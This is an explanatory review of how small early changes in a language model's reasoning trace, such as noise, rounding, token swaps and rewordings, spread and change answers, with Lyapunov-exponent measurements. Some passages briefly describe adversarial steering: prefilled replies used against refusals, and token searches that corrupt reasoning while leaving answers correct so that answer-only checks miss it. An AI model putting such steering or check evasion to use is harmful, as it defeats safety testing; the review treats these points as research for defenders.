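# How sensitive language-model reasoning is to small early changes

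## How a language model writes an answer and what counts as a small change

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. When a model reasons in writing before answering, changing one early token can affect all the text that follows, or the effect can disappear within a sentence. Researchers in machine learning and physics have begun to measure how often each happens and at which points in the text.

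An early example comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a trivia question that required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The model began writing a reasoning trace, the text before its final answer, and about 34 tokens in it had to produce a name. Up to that point, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Once the model wrote "Mia", nearly every continuation ended in the answer Mia Sara, an actress born on June 19 of a different year. Writing "Robin" there instead led to a completely different spread of answers. Two runs on the same question can therefore be identical up to a single name and still end in different answers. The incorrect run also made up support for its answer, placing Mia Sara in a film in which she did not appear.

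### The generation loop

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes text generation as a loop whose output returns as input. The loop starts from the context, meaning the question together with whatever the model has written so far. All the text up to a given position is the prefix for that position. The model converts each token of the context into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer adds an update to the hidden states it receives:

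$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer number, $x^{\ell}$ holds the hidden states of all the tokens, and $f^{\ell}$ is the computation inside layer $\ell$. Part of that computation, called attention, lets each token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens. An early disturbance can reach a later position only through attention. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) checked this in *Chaos in reason*. When they let each token attend only to itself, a disturbance in the prompt had no effect on the text that followed.

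After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the most recent token into a score for every token it could write next. These are large objects even in small models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, examined in detail, a hidden state has 896 numbers and there are 151,936 possible next tokens. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

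$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

The score of token $v$ is $z_v$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the highest-scoring token scores one point more than the second-highest. It is then about 2.7 times as probable as the second at temperature 1, about 7.4 times at temperature 0.5, and about 22,000 times at temperature 0.1. In the limit of temperature 0, the software always chooses the most probable token, a rule called greedy decoding. The software then appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the loop without changing the model's weights.

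The hidden states vary continuously, but each pass ends with one token from a fixed list. Under greedy decoding, a slight change in the hidden states alters the next token only if it makes a different token the most probable. A very small change can do this when the margin, the gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens, is close to zero. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two greedy runs on the same question at the point where they split. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

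These experiments often use greedy decoding (temperature 0) because any difference between two runs must then come from something the experimenter changed or from a difference in how the computer ran the model. At higher temperatures, two runs will usually differ by chance alone, and it takes many continuations from the same prefix to tell an effect from chance.

### What researchers change

The smallest perturbations don't change the text at first. Jaca, Török and Benedek added random noise with a total length between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to the vectors of a prompt, then ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding. The runs with and without noise initially produced identical tokens and differed only in their hidden states, where the difference sometimes shrank. Then one token changed, and the two texts separated quickly. About 90 percent of the pairs followed this pattern.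 The Lyapunov exponent, the usual measure of how fast nearby trajectories separate, is poorly suited to this pattern because it assumes smooth growth, while the growth here comes in jumps.

Rounding error has a similar effect without anyone adding noise. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server that handles many users' requests together changes the order of its additions when the number of requests in the batch changes. That number varies with the server's load, so a user who sends the same question twice at temperature 0 can receive two different texts.

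*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports evidence against hidden randomness in the hardware, at least on one machine, where an exact repeat of 60 greedy runs changed none of them. Running the same model through a procedure that checks four tokens at a time, however, changed the output for 90 of 150 prompts within 128 tokens. The number format also matters. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, under twelve combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size. The texts diverged on more than 90 percent of the problems in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and on 2.2 percent in a 32-bit format.

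Other perturbations change the trace itself. An experimenter can swap one token for another that the model might plausibly have written, as with "Mia" and "Robin". Bigelow and colleagues considered only alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent. They expected most of these swaps to change only the phrasing. They use the term "forking tokens" for the exceptions, where the swap leads to very different outcomes.

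An experimenter can also replace a whole sentence or step. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which researchers took a first reasoning step that contained the correct result and shifted that number by 1 or by 10. Final accuracy fell substantially. This change introduces a mistake, unlike adding noise. A model that reasons correctly from a wrong number will give a wrong answer, so the drop partly measures how often a model goes back and checks.

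Two other kinds of small change, a reworded question and prefill, come from outside the model's own writing. *perturber* (2026) covers edits to a question that a user could make by accident, such as a doubled space, a typo or a word mistaken for a similar one. It gives cases where such an edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although a separate model had rated both versions of the question as equivalent in meaning. Prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's reply and that the model must continue. It matters most for the refusal of harmful requests.

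"Small" means different things for different changes on this list. A researcher can set the length of the noise in advance, but a rewording has no such number. Counting changed tokens is a poor substitute, because a doubled space makes the token sequence longer, while a swapped word can flip the answer without changing the token count. The size of the shift in the model's hidden states is also an unreliable guide. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) points out that two rewrites can both cause large shifts while only one changes the answer. Results about rounding therefore do not carry over to rewording without separate evidence.

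### Wording, answers and accuracy

A perturbation can change the wording of a response, its final answer, or the model's accuracy over many questions. These effects occur separately more often than one might expect, and much confusion about "unstable" models comes from treating one as evidence of another.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy runs in BF16 with runs in FP16, another 16-bit format that rounds less coarsely. On 100 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the small model TinyLlama wrote identical text in both formats for 41 problems and reached the same final answer for 58, including 17 where the text differed. The gap between matching text and matching outcomes was far wider on programming tasks. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs for 26.2 percent of the tasks, but the two versions agreed on whether the program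 passed its tests for 97.6 percent. Two different programs can both pass or both fail, so two runs can differ in much of their text without any practical consequence.

Accuracy can hide changed answers when gains and losses cancel out. The same Qwen model scored 27 percent on 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 28 percent in FP16. It solved 18 problems in both formats, 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so about half of the problems it could solve at all depended on the number format. This probably depends a lot on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66 percent of the problems when prompted in its usual chat format, only 2 percent switched between right and wrong. *perturber* reports the same effect for rewordings. Swapping in easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model tested but left net accuracy almost unchanged.

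In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured all of these effects for one perturbation. They blocked the direct influence of a single prompt word on Qwen-3.5-4B and had the model answer again. The first word to differ between the old and new responses was an ordinary word in 54.7 percent of cases, and a number, logical term or name in the others. The reasoning changed in substance in 29.4 percent of responses, as judged by a language model. The final answer changed in 23.0 percent of responses: 13.5 percent went from wrong to right, 4.6 percent went from right to wrong, and the remaining 5 percent or so went from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy therefore rose by 8.9 points. This shows that a perturbation need not do harm, and that the change in accuracy is a poor measure of how many answers changed.

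### Random changes and chosen changes

Rounding errors and typos are not chosen for their effect, but a person who wants a particular result from a model can try many changes and keep the one that works. Experiments with random perturbations estimate the average effect of a change of a given size. That average can be tiny even when some change of the same size has a large effect in the direction the person wants.

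One reason to expect a wide gap is geometric. The model that Jaca and colleagues disturbed has hidden states of 1,536 numbers. A random change to such a state is spread across all 1,536 dimensions, so only about 1/39 of its length (one over the square root of 1,536) lies along any direction chosen beforehand. If a model is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, random noise will mostly lie outside them.

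Experiments that directly compare chosen changes with random ones find that the chosen changes have more effect. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, pushing one internal component of a Qwen model in a direction chosen by rule repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random pushes repaired none. Jiang and colleagues ranked the prompt words by influence on the response and blocked the highest-ranked word that the model itself had labeled irrelevant. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.3 to 81.2 percent, compared with 75.6 percent when they blocked a random word from the rest of those labeled irrelevant. Both studies chose changes meant to help the model, so they show how much selection adds but not how easily someone could use it to do damage. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) tests harmful changes. The researchers inserted random tokens into a question, then used a search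 to replace them with tokens meant to spoil the reasoning while leaving the answer correct, a kind of failure that a check of final answers alone would miss.

A model's sensitivity to random changes may tell us something about its vulnerability to changes an attacker chooses. If random changes at some position often alter the outcome, an attacker needs little effort or luck there, and a defender would want to know where such positions are. Bigelow and colleagues make a related point about safety testing, that users might lead a model down a dangerous path by accident or on purpose.

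However, an attacker is not limited to small or likely changes. Measurements of forking tokens leave out words that the model would almost never write, but a person who supplies the opening of a reply can write anything. A position may look stable under resampling only because the model rarely, if ever, produces the continuation that would change the answer.

Two questions remain. The first is which positions in a reasoning trace amplify small changes and which dampen them. The second is whether those positions explain actual failures, in particular when a model answers a harmful request after someone else has written the start of its reply, or gives a wrong answer after a rewording or an insertion of outside text. If they do, developers could find where a model needs protection using noise or resampling tests, which take fairly little compute. Otherwise, a model could pass all these tests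 and still be easy to steer.

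## Lyapunov exponents and other measures of how fast two runs separate

To compare how much different positions in a text amplify small changes, researchers need to measure how far apart two runs are and how fast the gap grows. Many have borrowed the Lyapunov exponent, which physicists use for weather and other systems in which small differences grow. It suits some computations inside a language model but is a poor fit for the text the model writes.

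### Exponential growth

Suppose two copies of a system start a small distance $d(0)$ apart and follow the same rule. If the distance grows by the same percentage at every step, then after $t$ steps

$$d(t) \approx d(0)\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. The copies separate if $\lambda$ is positive and approach each other if it is negative. With an exponent of 0.1 per token, the distance grows by about 10.5 percent with each token and doubles about every seven tokens.

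This growth has to stop somewhere. Say two runs start 0.0001 apart, and 1 is the typical distance between unrelated texts. At 0.1 per token, the runs become unrelated after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.0001)}{0.1} \approx 92 \text{ tokens}$$

After that, the distance levels off and can no longer be used to measure the rate of separation. A starting difference ten times smaller would delay this leveling off by only 23 tokens, while halving the exponent would double the time to 184 tokens. For the same reason, weather forecasts can predict only a limited time ahead, however accurate the initial data. Farid traces this idea to Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 found this sensitivity to initial conditions in a three-variable model of the atmosphere.

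The textbook definition takes two limits:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\; \lim_{d(0) \to 0}\; \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{d(t)}{d(0)}$$

Their order matters. The starting difference goes to zero first, so the distance never saturates, and only then does the time go to infinity. A model with a few dozen layers, or a response of a few hundred tokens, has no infinite time to offer. Researchers therefore use a finite-time exponent, the same rate over a limited number of steps. Farid's version for $K$ steps is

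$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K} \ln \sigma_{\max}\left(J_{K-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\right)$$

Each $J_k$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives describing how step $k$ changes a very small difference. The largest singular value of their product, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the factor by which all $K$ steps together stretch a difference in the most sensitive direction. A simpler method is to follow two actual runs and compute $\frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{d(K)}{d(0)}$, which gives the rate for one particular initial difference. Both measures depend on the starting point and the number of steps, so a finite-time exponent means little unless those are stated.

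A system whose state consists of $n$ numbers has $n$ exponents, one for each independent direction, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. A chaotic system must have a positive exponent, stay within a bounded region, and never settle into a repeating cycle. Repeatedly doubling a number drives two starting values apart exponentially, so the exponent is positive, but the process is not chaotic because the values grow without bound.

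### Across the layers of one pass

Within a single pass through a model, the layer number can take the place of time. Much of the theory concerns untrained networks with random weights. Farid reviews work from 2016 by Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues on very wide random networks, in which each layer multiplies a small difference between two inputs by a factor $\chi$. The inputs become more alike if $\chi$ is below 1 and separate if it is above 1, so $\ln \chi$ acts as an exponent per layer. Very deep networks can be trained only when $\chi$ is close to 1.

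For trained language models, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, proposed a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent":

$$q = \frac{\ln s_n - \ln s_m}{n - m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the size of a vanishingly small change to the hidden states at layer $m$, and $s_n$ is the size of the resulting difference at a later layer $n$. The "quasi" is there because each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at each step, and because the number of layers is fixed. The researchers tested the idea on a 40-layer Qwen2 model with the input "Cats are animals". They changed one of the 5,120 numbers in a hidden state, by 0.01 or by 1 percent of its value, and compared the next layer's output with the undisturbed output. They labeled each number in that output divergent if it moved by more than the original change, and convergent otherwise. Convergence dominated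 in the shallow layers and divergence was pronounced in the deep ones, which they took as a sign of chaotic regions deep in the model.

One short sentence is weak evidence for that. The labels also don't show whether the disturbance grew overall. If a change of size 1 in a single number moved all 5,120 numbers of the next hidden state by 0.05 each, each would be labeled convergent. But the total length of the change would be 0.05 × √5,120, or about 3.6, more than three times the original.

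Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5 percent of the values in each layer's output to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 percent. They interpreted this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But a Lyapunov exponent describes how one small difference grows or shrinks when nothing else disturbs the system, and this experiment interfered at every layer. The result shows that the model needs its small activations, which doesn't establish that it is sensitive to initial conditions.

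Jaca and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in another model, where a disturbance grew in the first few layers, leveled off, and shrank in the last ones. They tracked the disturbance's total length through the whole pass, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

Hidden states also tend to get longer from layer to layer. Li and colleagues measured growth of about 32 percent per layer up to layer 9 and about 8 percent per layer after that. A difference that grows at the same rate as the states remains the same fraction of them, so some of the apparent amplification may just be growth in scale. Farid corrects for this by subtracting the growth of the hidden states from each layer's exponent. He applied the corrected measure to training checkpoints of two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12, using eight prompts of 16 tokens. Over training, the average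 exponent per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one.

The sensitivity of the whole stack of layers rose much less than these figures suggest. Its exponent, averaged over depth and without the correction for growth in scale, rose only from 0.87 to between 1.11 and 1.18 in Pythia-70M, and from 0.45 to 0.58 in Pythia-160M. Farid attributes this to poor alignment between the directions in which successive layers stretch differences most. For example, if one layer stretches differences tenfold horizontally and shrinks them tenfold vertically, and the next does the reverse, each has an exponent of about 2.3, but together they leave every difference unchanged. Farid measured alignment as the logarithm of the whole stack's stretching divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's stretching, a ratio that equals 1 under perfect alignment. It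 fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. Adding up the sensitivities of single layers therefore greatly overstates the sensitivity of a trained model, at least in models this small.

### Looped transformers

The theory fits better when a model uses the same layers repeatedly. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through one block of layers several times before it produces the next token, so every loop follows the same rule. Ouro-1.4B runs a stack of 24 layers four times, according to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026). Huginn-0125 runs a block of four layers 32 times, with two separate layers before the loop and two after it. Ouro starts its loop from the token vectors, while Huginn starts from a separate state and feeds a fixed representation of the input back in on every loop, according to *Towards Looped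 Models Done Right, Part I* (2026).

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that Ouro is mildly chaotic over the steps measured, whereas Huginn converges in every dimension. In both models, large expansions in some parts nearly cancel large contractions in others. This cancellation is spread over 25 components in Ouro, while in Huginn it occurs between the component that feeds the input back in and the first layer block after it. Huginn's convergence thus depends on the balance between these two components, and feeding the input back in does not guarantee it. Measurements of the largest exponent at eight points in Huginn's training showed that the convergence appeared early and persisted.

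Calling a model "chaotic" requires caution if it normally runs four loops, because a Lyapunov exponent measured over four steps may describe only a transient. Running the loop for longer to get a better estimate takes the model outside its normal use.

Convergence doesn't imply a correct answer either. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) estimated the eight leading exponents in 304 runs of looped models. Runs that had learned a real algorithm tended to have widely spread exponents, meaning that they contracted quickly in some directions and slowly in others. Failed runs had eight nearly identical exponents, and some of these runs converged firmly on wrong answers. Ranking runs by the spread placed a run that extrapolated successfully above one that did not about 85 percent of the time, no better than ranking them by training accuracy.

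### Feeding back averages in place of tokens

Looped transformers repeat a computation before each token. To study repetition from one generation step to the next, Jones removed the choice of a token. An ordinary model picks one token and reads that token's vector at the next step. In Jones's loop, the model instead reads the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If " is" has a probability of 60 percent and " was" 40 percent, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for " is" plus 0.4 times the vector for " was". Soft Thinking, a published reasoning method, works similarly.

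Jones also kept the prompt fixed and replaced the previous blend at each step, so the context never grew. The state is then a single vector $x$, and the rule for the next state is

$$F(x) = \sum_v p_v(x)\, e_v$$

where $e_v$ is the vector of token $v$ and $p_v(x)$ its probability. This rule is smooth in ordinary transformers, and because every state is an average of token vectors, the states stay within a bounded region. Under these conditions a standard theorem guarantees that Lyapunov exponents exist for almost every typical starting point. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, the derivative of the loop is

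$$DF(x) = \frac{1}{T}\, \Sigma_p\, J_h(x)$$

The matrix $J_h$ measures how strongly the network's final hidden state responds to a change in its input, and $T$ is the temperature. $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's probabilities, which is large when several dissimilar tokens compete and close to zero when one token dominates. At very high temperatures, the factor $1/T$ shrinks differences. At very low temperatures, one token usually has nearly all the probability, so $\Sigma_p$ vanishes faster than $1/T$ grows. In long runs without any other intervention, Jones found chaos only in a band of intermediate temperatures.

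To estimate the exponent, Jones ran a second copy of the loop at a distance of $10^{-6}$ from the first. After each step he recorded the factor by which the distance had changed, then moved the copy back to $10^{-6}$ so that the distance never saturated. The exponent is the average logarithm of these factors. He counted a loop as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 per step and the states showed no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps. One detailed scan of Qwen2.5-0.5B varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed vector added to the hidden states, and 30 percent of the settings were chaotic by this criterion. Even without the vector, eleven of fourteen ordinary transformers became chaotic at some temperature.

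These exponents predict when runs separate. Jones reran 192 chaotic loops and 192 periodic ones in a 64-bit number format, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations into batches. The resulting rounding differences separated 190 of the chaotic pairs, usually near the step the exponent implied, while 182 of the periodic pairs stayed together for all 1,500 steps. But in the much coarser BF16 format, almost all pairs of both kinds separated within one or two steps. An exponent describes how very small differences grow, and BF16 rounding is apparently too coarse for it to matter whether a loop is chaotic or periodic.

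The exponent can be positive even when the text doesn't change. In one chaotic loop, the exponent was 0.091 per step, enough to double a small difference about every eight steps. Yet the most probable tokens formed the same repeating seven-token phrase for all 2,000 steps. A double line break remained the most probable token at the last position of the phrase, while its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

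Chaos in the loop also did not predict wrong answers in ordinary generation once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication problems whose prompts produced chaotic loops. After the adjustment, it was 0.15 points more accurate on them, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Discussions among several models

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) studied discussions among committees of five model agents in 12 scenarios, treating each round as one time step. It compared repeated discussions of the same scenario and estimated an exponent from the growing distance between the committees' average preferences. The instability persisted under deterministic execution, but the paper does not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

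Averaging preferences gives a state of fixed size, which solves one problem with measuring text. It also discards information, because two agents who swap positions leave the average unchanged. The gap between two runs also has little room to grow exponentially. If support for an option runs from 0 to 1 and two committees start 0.01 apart, the gap can grow at most a hundredfold. An exponent calculated from the first and last of 20 rounds therefore can't exceed about 0.23 per round, even if the committees reach opposite decisions after three rounds.

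In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) counted how often a small disturbance changed the text, instead of using a Lyapunov exponent. Five agents, all running Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding, debated three designs for a national health insurance system over 20 rounds. The researchers first checked that they could replay a discussion exactly, then disturbed one hidden state at a chosen token and looked for a change in the next ten tokens. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the margin between the two most likely next tokens was small, and in none of the 2,560 trials where it was large.

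They then let 15 of the changed discussions run to the end. The wording remained different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three. A single altered token can therefore change a committee's decision, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers selected these cases from disturbances that had already changed the text. They also didn't compare the committee with a single model working alone, so the experiment can't establish whether discussion itself amplifies the change.

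Other work finds that conversations between models settle down. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes debates on 20 controversial topics between pairs drawn from seven models. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved toward an end region that depended more on the model than on the topic. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents' opinions end up within the range spanned by their own underlying beliefs. Neither finding rules out sensitivity, because two discussions can end in the same broad region and still recommend different policies, much as two chaotic trajectories can separate without leaving a bounded region.

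### Why ordinary text resists the measure

Ordinary generation differs from Jones's loop in ways that undermine the exponent, the most basic being that tokens are discrete. If a greedy response has finite length and no two tokens ever tie for first place, a small enough disturbance to the prompt's vectors leaves every token unchanged. The textbook definition first shrinks the disturbance to zero, so it covers only disturbances of this kind. It describes how hidden states respond while the text stays the same and leaves out the change of token that drives the runs apart.

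Saturation also makes it hard to fit a growth rate. Normalization inside the model keeps hidden states within bounds, so the distance between two runs stops growing soon after their texts differ. This leaves very few points to fit between the first different token and the plateau.

The state also grows, because the model reads the entire context at each step. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, adds 768 numbers at each of its 12 layers for every new token, or more than 900,000 numbers over 100 tokens. The usual theory of long-run exponents assumes a state space of fixed size, but a model whose state keeps growing never returns to an earlier state. Comparing only the newest hidden states avoids the problem of growth, but once the texts differ, token 100 in one run may belong to a different step of the argument from token 100 in the other.

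A made-up case shows how badly a fit can go wrong. Suppose the distance between two runs stays at 0.0001 for 99 tokens and jumps to 0.5 at the 100th. A fit over the first 50 tokens gives an exponent of 0. The slope from start to end is

$$\frac{\ln(0.5/0.0001)}{100} \approx 0.085 \text{ per token}$$

A least-squares line through the logarithms of all 100 distances has a slope of about 0.005 and accounts for only 3 percent of their variation. None of these numbers matches how the runs separated. Steady growth at the end-to-end slope of 0.085 would put the runs about 0.007 apart at token 50, some 70 times the actual distance. If both runs continued to token 200 at a distance of 0.5, that slope would fall to 0.043, even though the model would be no less sensitive. If the jump had come at token 20, the slope over 100 tokens would still be 0.085. The exponent is therefore the same wherever the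 runs split, which is its most serious defect for anyone looking for sensitive positions.

Farid writes that the exponent for generation "has not been measured for language models", but his table of results lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. Both statements can be true if they refer to different quantities. Jaca and colleagues fitted finite-time exponents to ordinary text, but the fits were generally poor because the distance grew in jumps. Jones's exponents are well defined but describe a loop with no tokens and no growing context. Li and colleagues wrote down an exponent for repeated generation steps but did not measure it.

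Farid lists the full Lyapunov spectrum of a language model as an open problem. He asks how many directions expand along a forward pass and along a generation, and what dimension the resulting set of states has. He suggests first testing QR-based algorithms on models the size of GPT-2. These algorithms follow several small differences at once and apply the Jacobian to all of them at each step. They then make the differences perpendicular again so that they don't all collapse onto the fastest-growing direction. The average logarithm of the stretching in each direction gives one exponent. Farid hopes this would quantify exposure bias, the tendency of errors to build up because a model trains on existing text but then continues its own.

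The algorithm needs a derivative at every step, but choosing a token has no useful derivative. Researchers could hold the text fixed and measure only the hidden states, or replace tokens with weighted averages as Jones did, but neither method would capture an error that spreads by changing a word. They would also need a state of fixed size, perhaps the hidden states of the last few dozen tokens. At temperatures above 0, both runs would have to use the same random draws, or chance alone would separate them. The estimate should also stay the same when the initial difference changes. Jones used this check to catch spurious positive exponents caused by rounding, because these exponents rise as the initial difference shrinks. The result would still be an average over positions, so it would not show where runs split.

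### Substitutes for the exponent

The first-divergence position is the index of the first token at which two runs differ. In the made-up case it is 100, or 20 if the jump comes earlier, so it captures the timing that the slope misses. It requires no distance measure and no assumption about how the difference grows. Jaca and colleagues repeat the measurement over many small disturbances and take an earlier typical position to mean a more sensitive model. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai use a restricted version, checking whether the runs split within ten tokens of the disturbance. Some pairs never differ before the response ends, and leaving them out of the average makes the model look more sensitive than it is.

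This measure doesn't capture what happens before or after the split. A difference in the model's internal state may have been growing for a long time without changing a token, or two tokens may have been so nearly tied that almost any disturbance would have changed which one was chosen. After the split, the runs may reach opposite conclusions or the same conclusion in different words.

Distances between sentence embeddings address the difference between rewording and a change of content. A separate model converts each sentence into a vector, its embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine distance

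$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Two phrasings of one step should therefore be close together. The weakness is that small edits can matter enormously in reasoning. "The total is 42" and "The total is 43" are nearly the same sentence, and an embedding may place them close together even though only one is correct. Comparing sentences in order also goes wrong when one run uses an extra sentence for the same step. Dynamic time warping, one of the methods that Jaca and colleagues applied, reduces this problem by letting one sentence match several in the other run. Embedding distances still saturate, so fitting an exponent to them brings back the earlier difficulties.

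The remaining substitute compares where the runs are likely to end. Researchers generate many continuations from each of two prefixes and record the share that reaches each final answer. If $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares for answer $a$, one common distance between these outcome distributions is the total variation distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p_a - q_a|$$

If 70 percent of continuations from one prefix reach answer A and 30 percent reach B, while 40 percent from the other prefix reach A and 60 percent reach B, the total variation distance between the two answer distributions is 0.3. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It counts only differences in the final answer, so replacing a word with a synonym does not increase it, but changing a digit can if the answer changes as a result. This makes it the most direct measure of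 whether an early token affects the result.

Comparing answer distributions also takes the most computation, and chance adds noise. With 100 continuations from each prefix and two equally likely answers, two identical distributions will still appear about 0.06 apart on average. The measure misses any change in the reasoning that doesn't affect the answers, such as an invented fact in support of a correct conclusion. It can also miss rare outcomes, which is a particular problem in safety testing. If a prefix leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 continuations, a sample of 100 has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

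## How a difference too small to see changes the next token

Most of the disturbances in these experiments never change the text. To change an answer, a disturbance must persist inside the network until the model reaches a token choice close enough for the disturbance to alter. Researchers have measured both steps, though mostly in small models.

### A hidden phase, then a jump

The most detailed record comes from Jaca and colleagues, who added slight noise to the prompts given to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In most pairs of runs, the disturbance stayed inside the network without changing the text until one token flipped and the two texts diverged.

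In a typical pair, the finite-time exponent was negative at first and turned positive only when the tokens differed, so the disturbance did not have to grow steadily during the hidden phase. This helps explain why exponential curves fitted so poorly. The position of the first different token varied widely, even though the disturbances were all of similar size.

Sentence embeddings gave smoother curves that rose more gradually before the plateau. Each embedding summarizes many tokens, which blurs sudden changes, so the smoother curves don't show that the model itself drifts gradually.

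Jaca and colleagues describe this behavior as chaotic and offer two more pieces of evidence. The first is the recurrence plot, which marks every pair of moments in a response at which the hidden states are close. In the last layer, the plots contain many short diagonal lines, which appear when two stretches of a run resemble each other for a while and then diverge. Plots of Lorenz's weather model look similar. The second is that the hidden states occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available. Neither pattern is specific to chaos. Ordinary text repeats phrases and formats, and the researchers traced some of the more regular patterns to lists and repeated templates. The findings about the hidden phase and the jump are more secure, because they don't depend on whether the system counts as chaotic.

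The researchers repeated their layer-by-layer measurements on Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. However, their analysis of how generated texts separate covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### What stretches a disturbance and what shrinks it

Each layer of these models has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. A normalization step rescales the input to each block, and a residual connection adds the block's output to the state that went in. Jaca and colleagues calculated how each of these parts changes a very small disturbance.

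The feed-forward block mostly enlarges a disturbance. It did so in every layer when the disturbance was in the block's most sensitive direction. Averaged over random directions, it did so in all but the first few layers, and the enlargement increased toward the end of the network.

Attention can stretch a disturbance in two ways. If $A$ holds the attention weights, $X$ the hidden states, and $W$ the matrices that transform the content passed between tokens, the change in the output is

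$$\delta Y = (\delta A)\,X\,W + A\,(\delta X)\,W$$

In the second term, each token receives a weighted average of the disturbances in the tokens it attends to. The weights add up to 1, so the average can't be larger than the largest disturbance, and only $W$ can enlarge it. The first term describes a change in the weights themselves. A token may now draw more on one earlier word and less on another, and if the two words are very different, even a slight change in the weights can have a large effect. This term would vanish if every token attended to a single other token, but the measured attention was much more spread out. Over a whole sequence, the greatest possible stretching factor exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

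Normalization works in the opposite direction. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ numbers, the common version has the Jacobian

$$J = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{|x|^2}\right), \qquad S = \frac{|x|}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $S$ is the typical size of the numbers in $x$. The bracket removes the part of the disturbance that points along the state itself, and the factor $1/S$ scales what remains. If $S$ is 10, a disturbance of length 1 at right angles to the state comes out with length 0.1. The state shrinks by the same factor, though, so this disturbance is no smaller relative to the state than before. If $S$ is below 1, the step enlarges the disturbance. Normalization therefore keeps growth in check without making the network forget a disturbance.

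The residual connection copies the incoming state past each block, including the part of the disturbance that normalization removed from the block's input. It therefore carries a disturbance forward even when the block doesn't respond to it.

Together, these parts produce the early growth, plateau and late decline that the researchers saw across the layers. On the plateau, the disturbance was almost exactly proportional to the original noise. For very small noise, the disturbance instead stayed at a floor of about 0.0005, which is the distance between neighboring FP16 numbers from 0.5 to 1, where most of the hidden-state values lay. The noise in the generation runs was about the same size, so rounding probably contributed to the hidden differences there too.

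### Limiting how far back the model can look

If attention carries a disturbance forward, limiting attention should change when two runs diverge. Jaca and colleagues tested this by adding noise of length 0.0001 to the prompt and letting each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens.

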